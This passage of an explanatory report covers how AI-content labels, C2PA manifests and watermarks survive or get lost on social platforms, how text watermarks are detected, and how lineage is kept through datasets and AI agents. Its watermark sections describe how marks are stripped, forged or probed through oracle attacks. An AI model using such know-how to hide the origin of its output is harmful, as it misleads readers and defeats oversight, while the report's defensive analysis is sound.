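- C2PA recommends that programs declare whether their list of edits is complete.
- Programs can state which version of the specification they used. The critics had named missing version numbers as one reason that checking programs disagree.
- Manifests can go into live video, Ogg Vorbis audio and very large AVI files. They can also go into plain text, as a run of invisible characters.

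C2PA has loosened its rules on excluded ranges, contrary to what the critics want. Version 2.2 allowed the byte-range method to leave out ordinary metadata, and version 2.3 made exclusions in the block-based method more flexible. More software can now change a caption or location without breaking the manifest, but the manifest then doesn't protect those fields.

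## Uploading to social media platforms and downloading again

Social media platforms usually re-encode the photos and videos that people upload, so the original manifest no longer matches the copies that viewers see. But the platform receives the original file first and can do three separate things with a label inside it:

- read the label on arrival
- show users a notice, such as "AI info" on Instagram
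- keep the label in the file it sends to viewers, so that anyone who downloads the file can check it.

A platform can read a video's manifest and show viewers a notice based on it without keeping the manifest in the file. Suppose someone uploads an AI-generated video with a manifest. The platform's software reads in the manifest that an AI model made the video and notes this in its own record of the post. Other software then makes smaller copies for different screens and leaves the manifest out of them. When a viewer opens the post, the app displays one of these copies with a notice based on the platform's record. The notice is correct, but it is attached to the post rather than stored in the video file. Someone who downloads the video therefore gets a file with no manifest, and a second platform that receives this file has no manifest to read.

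A platform can also read a label without showing it to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

C2PA advises against removing a manifest completely without replacing it with a link to a copy stored elsewhere. A platform that wants small files could use such a link and still give viewers access to each file's history.

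Many platforms say they read labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, lists nine platforms that say they look for marks attached when content was made, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024).

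### The first tests, in October 2025

Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI and described the video as AI-made, then posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. None kept the manifest. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

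TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. The test also used only one video, so it can't show how often a platform misses a label. It is stronger evidence that platforms strip manifests, since all eight did so.

Indicator ran a much larger test in the same period. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms showed a notice on 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. TikTok recognised content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators, which they don't need a shared standard to recognise. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings.

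### Generators and platforms that don't match

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each showed a notice on 67% of the items, YouTube on about half and TikTok on about a third. Instagram showed one on only 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC attributed much of the difference to where each generator writes its label and where each platform checks for one. OpenAI, Google and Meta all use the same IPTC vocabulary, called Digital Source Type, to state that AI made the content. OpenAI and Google put this statement inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in the file's ordinary, unsigned metadata. A platform that checks only one of these places misses labels in the other.

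The table shows which content each platform recognised in March 2026, as far as IPTC reported it.

| Generator | Where it puts the label | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest | TikTok | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, in a simpler form | Apparently none | All | All | Not stated | All |
| Google | C2PA manifest, in a more complex form | Apparently none | All | None | Not stated | Not stated |
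| Meta AI | Unsigned IPTC field | Some | None | Recognised | None | None |

The entries marked "apparently none" follow from IPTC's conclusion that Instagram seemed to check the unsigned field but not C2PA manifests.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. In this test, LinkedIn put a notice on every image from OpenAI and Google but on none from Meta AI, so 67% wasn't the chance of any given AI image getting a notice there. If Indicator posted equal numbers of images from each generator, Instagram recognised fewer than half of those from Meta's own tool.

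Pinterest checked both places but still failed to read Google's manifests, though it read OpenAI's. The two companies used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Google's statements were more complex. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that companies can implement the standard differently. It advises buyers to check that a product attaches, preserves and displays Content Credentials in their actual work, and warns that products outside C2PA's testing programme may not work with others. By May 2026, 54 products had passed that programme.

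IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both the signed and the unsigned metadata. This would be an easy improvement, and it would probably have helped Meta's images on LinkedIn and OpenAI's on Instagram in March. But anyone can edit the unsigned field, so a platform that relies on it can show a false notice.

Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the result. Some labels may therefore disappear before the platform receives the file.

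### The September 2026 audit

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of these systems with a wider range of generators. On 21 September 2026, the researchers asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so there were 17 files. They checked each file for labels and posted it publicly from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok and X. They posted only the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a notice.

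Eleven of the 17 files had a C2PA manifest that a public checking tool could read. Four others had an AI label in their metadata but no readable manifest, and three of these also had a visible watermark. The last two, from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. The table groups the results by type of label.

| Platform | Notices on files with a readable manifest | Notices on other files | All files |
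| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 7 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 8 |

Instagram went from the lowest score in March to the highest in September. The two audits used different files, but both included content from OpenAI and Google, which Instagram apparently missed in March. Instagram has probably started reading C2PA manifests since then.

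Other platforms didn't always show a notice, even when the manifest was readable. TikTok recognised Adobe's video but not Adobe's image, OpenAI's image and video, or an image from the generator Runway. X didn't recognise any of the four files from Adobe and CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's parent company.

YouTube did not recognise OpenAI's video, although it had recognised all of OpenAI's content in March. The researchers made the video with OpenAI's developer tools, which may write the manifest differently. They tested only one image and one video from each generator, so the failure could also have been a temporary fault.

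The researchers found no machine-readable label in Luma's files, yet Instagram showed a notice on the image and YouTube showed one on the video. These platforms must therefore sometimes use another method, such as recognising a visible watermark or analysing the picture itself.

### What a downloaded file contains

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which labels remained. Ordinary users could download Instagram videos, X images and all TikTok files. For YouTube, the researchers used the platform's tools for creators.

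The platforms had removed most of the original labels, except for signals, including invisible watermarks, that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own label to the downloaded files, both in the metadata and as Content Credentials. Some YouTube downloads also had C2PA data.

TikTok's approach improves on what the Washington Post found a year earlier, when no platform's copy had any Content Credentials. If someone downloads an AI video from TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the second platform has a label to read. But TikTok can add this label only after recognising the video as AI-made. The new label also doesn't restore the original manifest, so someone who checks the file may learn that AI made it but not which tool or company was involved.

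A file can also lose its label before it reaches social media, when someone downloads it from the generator. In December 2025, OpenAI told WBUR (2025), a public radio station, that downloaded Sora videos included C2PA metadata. A month later, The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported a test in which Sora's download button produced a video file with Content Credentials, but the browser's save option produced one without them.

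The Decoder's test doesn't explain the difference. The web page may have been playing an unsigned copy, much as the blog in the previous section displayed a smaller, unsigned version of its signed photo. If so, the saved file had no label because the copy on the page never had one.

Fast Company found that dragging an OpenAI image out of the web page sometimes removed its label. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the problem, and Adobe, which runs the checking tool, said the fault was OpenAI's. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that saving an AI video to a laptop before posting it on another platform removed metadata that many services rely on. People save files in these ways for ordinary reasons, so a missing label doesn't show that anyone meant to hide a file's origin.

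Some versions of a generator may also not add labels. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. OpenAI seems to have changed this since, because the video from the developer tool in the September 2026 audit had a readable manifest.

### New platform rules

Platforms have recently started to rely more on their own detection systems and on creators' statements. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that from May 2026 it would add a notice when its systems detected significant realistic AI use that the creator hadn't declared. It also moved notices for realistic AI content from the description to below the player for long videos, and onto the video itself for Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

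YouTube creators can remove a notice they think is wrong, with a few exceptions, such as when a video's C2PA metadata labels it as entirely AI-generated. YouTube therefore trusts this metadata more than its own detection system, which is sensible because a signed statement from the generator is better evidence than a guess based on the picture.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing notices explaining why its automated system flagged a post. The explanations should make it easier for creators to dispute mistakes, and X can use their responses to improve the system.

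On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook announced penalties for realistic AI content that its creators haven't declared. Instagram will stop recommending it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook will also limit such posts and notify their creators, who can regain recommendations by declaring the AI use or winning a review. Repeatedly failing to declare AI use can lead to restrictions on a creator's whole profile or page (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

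These penalties may lead to more notices. Creators have had a reason to avoid adding notices, since several studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with content labelled as AI-made. But a creator's declaration is stored in the platform's record of the post, so it is lost when someone downloads the video unless the platform also writes it into the file, as TikTok does with its own notices.

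### What the audits cannot show

The upload tests used content that researchers had just made with AI tools. Ordinary users often trim a video, add captions or repost a file from another platform, and each step can remove a label before the upload. But users can also declare AI content themselves, and tests with default settings measure only automatic notices. The share of ordinary AI posts with a notice could therefore be lower or higher than in the tests.

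Rijsbosch and colleagues came closer to measuring ordinary use by collecting 10,722 public posts in August 2026. They searched for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and for AI-related terms. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts and identified 75 as deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Of the 43 deepfakes from searches that didn't mention AI, 14 (33%) had a notice. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

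These figures don't give a rate for whole platforms, because the sample was small and came from particular searches. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they hadn't identified as AI-made had notices. The study can't show whether the other 29 deepfakes still had labels that the platforms ignored or had already lost them.

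So far the companies have mainly published totals, though they could provide better figures. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' declarations. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days in October 2024, people saw notices on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Neither company states how much AI content went unlabelled, so nobody can calculate what share they labelled.

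Meta's figures suggest that few people look for more information. Facebook displayed its notices more than 380 billion times in those 29 days, and users clicked on them or took another action about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 views. Notices that appear only in a post's description probably reach very few people. In the August 2026 sample, 40% of Instagram's notices and 18% of YouTube's appeared only there.

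The upload tests also can't measure how often platforms mistake a genuine photo for an AI image, because they used only AI-made files. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right". Under Facebook's new rule, a photographer whose genuine picture triggers the system can ask for a review, but could also restore the picture's reach by declaring that AI made it. The picture would then have a false AI notice.

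## Using watermarks and fingerprints to recover a lost label

A watermark is part of a photo's pixels, so it can reach viewers even when a platform strips the photo's manifest and any other label stored in or beside the file. If the watermark contains an identification number, a checking program can use that number to find a copy of the missing manifest in a database. C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint that serves this purpose a soft binding.

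### Why a signal in the content lasts longer

Changing one byte breaks a hard binding. A watermark tolerates far more change because the encoder spreads many small adjustments across the picture or sound, and the decoder combines the evidence from all of them. Compressing a photo disturbs some of the adjustments but usually leaves enough to read. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe signatures and AI watermarks as opposites because a signature should break if someone alters the document, while a watermark should remain detectable.

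This durability has drawbacks. A watermark has room for little more than an identification number, such as the 68-bit one in an example from Adobe's programming guide, *CAI Soft binding resolution API*. Because the signal is noisy, a decoder can miss a real watermark or find one in an unmarked picture. Young and colleagues note that such errors become more common if several tools add watermarks to the same file. A watermark is also useless unless someone runs the decoder, and recovering the label requires someone to maintain a database of manifests.

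### Recovering a manifest with a watermark

In an example from C2PA, a photojournalist expects some platforms to strip her manifest, so she watermarks the photo before publishing it. The watermark changes the pixels, so her editing program has to add it before computing the hard binding. If she adds it later, she has to sign the photo again with another manifest. She also stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.

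A reader later finds the photo on social media without its manifest. The reader's software recovers it in five steps:

1. It runs a decoder on the picture and reads the identification number.
2. It sends the number to a repository, along with the name of the watermarking method. C2PA keeps a list of approved methods so that different programs use the same names.
3. The repository returns the IDs of any matching manifests. There may be none or several.
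4. The software downloads the stored manifest.
5. It checks the manifest's signature and compares its hard binding with the file.

Adobe runs a service like this for pictures marked with its TrustMark watermark. The software sends Adobe the picture as well as the number, so the service can also search by fingerprint.

The watermark can lead to the right manifest even after a platform shrinks the photo, but the comparison in the last step fails for any resized copy. The reader learns what the photojournalist recorded about the original, but not whether someone altered the photo after she signed it.

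Young and colleagues assessed 60 possible combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. They had high confidence in 20. In 16 of these, the file still had a valid manifest of its own, so there was nothing to recover. The other four relied on a watermark, and in all four the file matched the hash in the recovered manifest. Confidence in a recovered manifest is therefore highest when someone has removed or replaced the file's manifest but left the rest of the file unchanged. Confidence is low after re-encoding, and Young and colleagues advise against showing those results to people who might trust them too much.

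If checking tools followed this advice strictly, the public would rarely see a recovered label for a picture from social media. A reasonable compromise would be to show the thumbnail from the recovered manifest beside the copy and state clearly that the copy differs from the signed file. Readers could then spot an added person, though they might miss a smaller change.

A recovered manifest can also belong to the wrong picture, because an attacker may be able to transfer a watermark from one picture to another. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest. The checking program computes the same kind of fingerprint from the picture being checked, and a large difference suggests that the watermark came from another picture. This comparison catches a completely different picture more reliably than a small edit. Young and colleagues warn that a minor modification may change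 a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

Recovery can work better inside one organisation. In another of C2PA's examples, a newsroom receives a signed photo but uses some older programs that drop manifests, so it adds a watermark on arrival and stores the manifest in its own repository. After the older programs have finished, a newer one reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and lists it as an ingredient in a new manifest. Readers can then trace the published photo back to the photographer. This works because the newsroom controls every step and knows which repository to search. A member of the public may not know where to search, so C2PA describes a shared service that would match each watermark to the right repository.

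### Looking up a fingerprint instead

A checking program can instead use a fingerprint, by computing a code from the copy and searching a database for the same or similar codes. Fingerprinting doesn't alter the original, so a photo agency could register pictures it published years ago. It also doesn't rely on a mark that a platform could damage, although heavy editing can change the code too much for a match.

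Young and colleagues nevertheless trust watermarks more for recovery. A watermark gives one specific number, while a fingerprint search measures resemblance and may return several candidates. Two different pictures can also produce the same fingerprint, which is called a hash collision. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches. The reviewer needs something to compare, such as a thumbnail of each original, and storing thumbnails costs much more than storing fingerprints alone. Video adds to the cost because the database may need a fingerprint for every frame and for the soundtrack. A company that adopts a better fingerprint method may be unable to convert its old database.

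Most fingerprints describe the whole file, so a search may miss a person or object copied into a different scene. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are useful to investigators who can examine each match, but are not suitable for giving the public automatic answers.

Their ranking gives a fingerprint match the lowest level of confidence even when the file also matches the hard binding in the manifest the fingerprint led to. That is too low, because a matching hash is equally strong evidence whether a watermark or a fingerprint led to the manifest. Their objections are stronger when the hash doesn't match, as is usual after an upload.

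The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends combining watermarks and fingerprints, since a fingerprint may still find the manifest if the watermark is unreadable.

### How watermarks fare under ordinary processing

Invisible watermarks can survive uploads, as the September 2026 platform audit found for files from Google and OpenAI. But the researchers hadn't edited the files before uploading them.

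Cropping caused far more trouble for Meta's watermark, Content Seal. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a test in which Reuters made 40 images with Meta's generator, Muse Image. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals. After Reuters cropped them to roughly a third or a half of their size, the detector missed 55%. Meta had said on its website that the detector could identify its images even after a crop. The company replied that the tool was still a preview. The test covered only one generator, and its crops were fairly heavy, so trimming an edge may do much less harm.

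A screenshot copies the pixels on the screen, so a watermark has a good chance of surviving. Photographing the screen alters the image more, because the camera adds its own angle, lighting and grid of pixels. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports one case in which Google's detector missed the company's SynthID watermark in a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. The EBU doesn't give a failure rate, but warns that strong compression, filters or edits can also cause misses.

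AI editing presents a different problem, because many AI editors redraw the picture. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, explain how this can erase a watermark by accident. A diffusion editor first mixes the picture with random noise, then removes the noise in steps while following the user's instruction. The noisy picture is

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and a is the share of the original's signal power that remains. A stronger edit uses a smaller a.

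Suppose a is 0.5 and the watermark shifts each pixel by 0.01 on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After mixing, the watermark's shift is about 0.007 and the noise is about 0.71, or 100 times larger. A decoder might still find the pattern by averaging over many pixels. But the editor then rebuilds the picture to look like the images it was trained on, and it hasn't learned to reproduce the watermark. This can remove the watermark even when the user only asked for a brighter sky. The paper's results tables are hypothetical, so the paper supports this explanation but doesn't show how often the failure happens.

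The size of the loss depends on both the watermark and the edit. In Jia and colleagues' figures, for example, VINE-R survived regeneration far better than conversion to video. Those figures and the Reuters results don't apply to sound recordings or to watermarks made for video, where compression discards different information.

Skilled attackers can also remove even strong image and audio watermarks deliberately, with little visible or audible damage, according to Young and colleagues.

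### Text watermarks and the word-choice test

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the classic method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ.

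If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, setting δ to 2 raises the green word's chance from 50% to about 88%. But if a red word has a 99.9% chance and all the alternatives are green, its chance only falls to 99.3%. The watermark therefore has little effect where only one word makes sense.

To check a text, a detector recomputes the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the standard test:

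z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- T is the number of tokens tested.
- g is the number of green tokens among them.
- γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and so the share of green tokens to expect in unmarked text.

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies.

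Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. About 100 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The z-score is (130 − 100) / 7.1, or about 4.2. The table shows what happens if someone rewrites half the text as a single block or quotes only 50 of its tokens.

| Text | Tokens tested | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found, on average | z | Chance of a score this high in unmarked text |
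| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Half rewritten | 200 | 100 | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| 50-token quotation | 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |

Rewriting half the text removes half the extra green tokens. A quotation a quarter as long as the original, with the same proportion of green tokens, has half the z-score because the score grows with the square root of the length. Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than rewriting the same number of words in one block, because each changed word also alters the green lists for the words just after it.

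A z-score of 2.1 is weak evidence against any one writer. If a university tested 10,000 essays that students had written themselves and flagged every score above 2.1, it would wrongly flag about 170. With a threshold of 4.2, it would probably flag none, but it would miss many watermarked texts that someone had edited or shortened. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the miss rate also depends on how much choice the model had between words.

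Published results for short texts differ widely. In the 2023 paper, a moderate δ of 2 gave an average z-score above 5 in as few as 35 tokens, but with beam search, which compares several possible continuations and so produces more green tokens. PaperCheck (2026), a company blog post, cites a 2026 evaluation in which detectors missed 70% of unedited short passages marked with the 2023 method and 80% of those marked with a research version of SynthID. The post is a secondhand source, but the arithmetic supports its figures better than it supports the claim that watermarks work on any paragraph.

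### The text watermarks now in use

The best-known commercial text watermarks use a newer approach than the green-list method. Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Google had a text watermark in use. OpenAI had developed one for research but hadn't released it.

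Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, using a version of Google's published SynthID-Text method. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between plausible words such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words supply the randomness instead, so the method doesn't favour a fixed set of words. Someone with the key can test whether the word choices match it. Longer texts give stronger evidence, although the z formula above doesn't apply directly.

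The watermark stays with the text when someone copies and pastes it, whereas a label stored in the file would be lost. It is weaker in short passages, factual statements and computer code, which leave fewer choices of words. It therefore can't reliably replace the commit trailers that a squash merge drops, though comments in the code may carry some of the watermark. If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word.

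A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. A negative result is also inconclusive. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing and short length among the causes of a missing mark. The watermark now covers many older models too, but for six of them it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much word choice varies.

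Anthropic's Claude attaches Content Credentials to supported images but doesn't watermark them, so if a program strips the manifest, there is no watermark to help recover it.

Even a weak text watermark could help researchers estimate how much AI text a website contains. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each person. Suppose a detector finds 30% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of others. If it flags 4% of a large sample, the share of watermarked posts, p, satisfies 0.04 = 0.3p + 0.01(1 − p), so p is about 10%. The estimate can be accurate even though the detector misses most watermarked posts. The researchers would need to know both error rates for that kind of text, and the estimate would leave out text from AI models without a watermark they could read.

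### Who can run the detectors

A watermark usually requires the company's own detector. The table combines EBU's survey of tools from summer 2026 with Anthropic's current help page.

| Company | Who can check | What the tool accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Anyone, through Gemini | Images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | Anyone | Images and audio |
| Meta | Anyone, in a preview | Images, audio and video |
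| TikTok | Anyone, in a preview | Images and video |
| Anthropic | Approved organisations | Text |

Each tool is designed to detect its own company's content. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID technology, but the EBU still describes each company's detector as limited to that company's output. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several tools, and negative results from all of them wouldn't rule out a generator that has no detector.

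Seven of thirteen companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector when new legal duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined the companies, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno, and ran 243 tests. Of the six companies with a detector, only one had a tool that identified every image from its own generator. Indicator published the results on 12 August, so some companies may have released or improved their tools since then.

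These results are for whole detectors, some of which check for manifests as well as watermarks. A miss could mean that the generator added no mark, that the mark didn't survive or that the detector failed to read it, but the result for the user is the same in each case.

Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Most people therefore can't test for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

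Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model uses a watermark, even without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a method for green-list watermarks. A tester repeatedly has the model choose among the same plausible words, keeping the few words just before the choice fixed while changing the earlier text, then repeats this with different words just before the choice. If the model consistently avoids a word after one set of preceding words but not after another, a green list may be responsible, though an ordinary preference for certain phrases can look the same. The method tests the model and not a particular document, so it can't help a teacher check an essay.

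Companies also restrict detectors because wide access helps attackers remove a watermark or forge one on a genuine photo. Young and colleagues describe an "oracle attack", in which someone submits many altered copies of a file and uses the results to learn how the watermark works. They recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens its detector to the public. For tools that look for traces of AI generation instead of a watermark, they also suggest limiting the number of checks and withholding confidence scores. Both precautions would make sense for watermark detectors too, although without the score, an honest user couldn't tell a strong match from a borderline one.

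## Tracking data through datasets and AI agents

A watermark can show that an AI model probably wrote a report, but not where the report's facts came from. Tracing those facts requires lineage, a record of which sources and steps produced a piece of data. Lineage is harder to keep than the labels in earlier sections. A cropped photo has one obvious original and still looks like it, while a paragraph that a model wrote after reading six web pages may not share a sentence with any of them.

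### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's standard for describing lineage, PROV, dates from 2013. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe its three core classes:

- An entity is a piece of data, such as a web page, a dataset or a summary.
- An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as training a model or writing a summary.
- An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity.

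PROV uses named links to connect data, activities and agents. Suppose a company's AI purchasing assistant reads a stock database and a supplier's web page, then writes a note about reordering paper cups. The writing activity "used" the database record and the web page, the note "was generated by" that activity, and the activity "was associated with" the assistant. A program can follow these links backwards to find the note's sources. If the web page turns out to be wrong, the program can follow them forwards to find everything that relied on it.

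A link shows that an activity used a source, but not which words of the result came from it. PROV supplies only the vocabulary for describing links, and the tools have to record them. If one tool in a series doesn't, nothing made afterwards can be traced back past that tool.

PROV's agents include people and every kind of software. From here on, "agent" means an AI agent.

### Licences missing from datasets

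Researchers have measured the loss of licence information better than the loss of most other lineage information. A licence often sets conditions on what people make from the data, so its terms may need to pass from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to software that uses the model.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing AI models) and Papers with Code (an index of research).

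| Site | No licence listed | Too permissive, as published | Too permissive, counting only listed licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 9.1% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 2.2% |

The published "too permissive" figures include datasets whose restrictive licence the site didn't list. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves those datasets out. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

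The researchers could often tell whether a dataset's licence had gone missing or never existed, which isn't possible for most unlabelled photos. Of the 1,289 datasets with no licence on Hugging Face, they found a licence elsewhere for 894 and none for the other 395.

Repackaging also hid where the text came from. Developers combine datasets into collections and later reuse them, often citing only the papers that introduced the collections. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to recover the original sources. The audit is now three years old, so the sites' current listings may be better or worse.

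### From dataset to model to software

Developers on Hugging Face often build a model by fine-tuning someone else's, and can name this "parent" in the new model's tags. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to trace family trees among 1.86 million models. In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, the two models had different licences. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to more open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the terms. When a model derived from a Gemma-licensed parent had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack Gemma's restrictions.

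A model card describes how a model works and what it is for. Derived models also had shorter cards, on average about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card does little harm if it leads readers to the parent's card, but it can't do that if the developer also left out the parent's name.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models, and from models to the software projects whose code loads them. By their rules, 17.5% of dataset-to-model links conflicted with the dataset's licence, and 35.5% of model-to-project links conflicted with the model's licence.

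The second figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used, and under the European Union's rules it was 3.2%. Most of the gap probably comes from licences written specially for AI models. These commonly require later software to include the original terms, a requirement the EU's rules don't cover well. Only 0.4% of links from models with these licences led to a project with the same type of licence. This may overstate the loss, because a project that downloads the model each time it runs may not contain a copy of it, and it is debatable whether such a project has to include the licence.

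Permissive licences let people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice. In a follow-up audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of 4,077 models had a tag such as "MIT" but not the licence text. Only 27.59% of models trained on a dataset with both the text and the notice kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of applications using a model with both kept the model's notice.

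The 27.59% figure is based on only about 23 datasets, because so few qualified. But 74.2% of the GitHub applications had their own licence text and copyright notice. Their developers knew how to label software, yet they rarely passed on the model's notice.

### From a web page to a summary

Lineage inside an AI agent is harder to measure because the records are mostly private. To trace where a single fact could carry a label, suppose the purchasing assistant fetches the supplier's web page, which gives a minimum order of 500 cups.

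When the assistant fetches a page, the software that runs it has the page's address and the time, and can store both. Souza and colleagues' system logs each tool's inputs and outputs, so its log would contain the address and the page's text. FIDES, the system in Costa, Köpf and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), adds a metadata field to the tool's result. The field can hold one label for the whole page or a separate label for each part. If the assistant uses a download script instead, the saved file may have no label, as with scripted downloads on Windows.

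The software then adds the page to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it responds. Costa and colleagues describe the context as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. The "tool" role shows that the text didn't come from the user, but not which website it came from. FIDES therefore keeps a label with each message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling text by its web address, but notes that this is difficult because the model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may mix several sources.

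Next, the model writes a summary: "You have 120 cups left, and the minimum order is 500." The first number came from the company's database and the second from the web page, but nothing in the sentence shows this. When ordinary software adds two numbers, the variables it uses are known, so another program can work out the label of the result. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls doing the same for a language model an open challenge, because any part of the context might have influenced any word of the response.

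Souza and colleagues' log links the whole response to the whole prompt. Someone can trace the summary to a prompt that contained the web page, but then has to read the prompt to find the number. The model could also cite the page in its summary, though it can get a citation wrong as easily as a fact.

### What memory leaves out

Agents with long-term memory usually save short notes instead of whole conversations. A company's agent might save "The minimum order is 500 cups". Weeks later, that note could be read as a supplier's condition or as the company's own policy.

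*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, recommends storing details with each memory, including the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the memory, the supporting evidence and how the agent transformed it. Without these details, anyone checking the memory later can examine only its wording.

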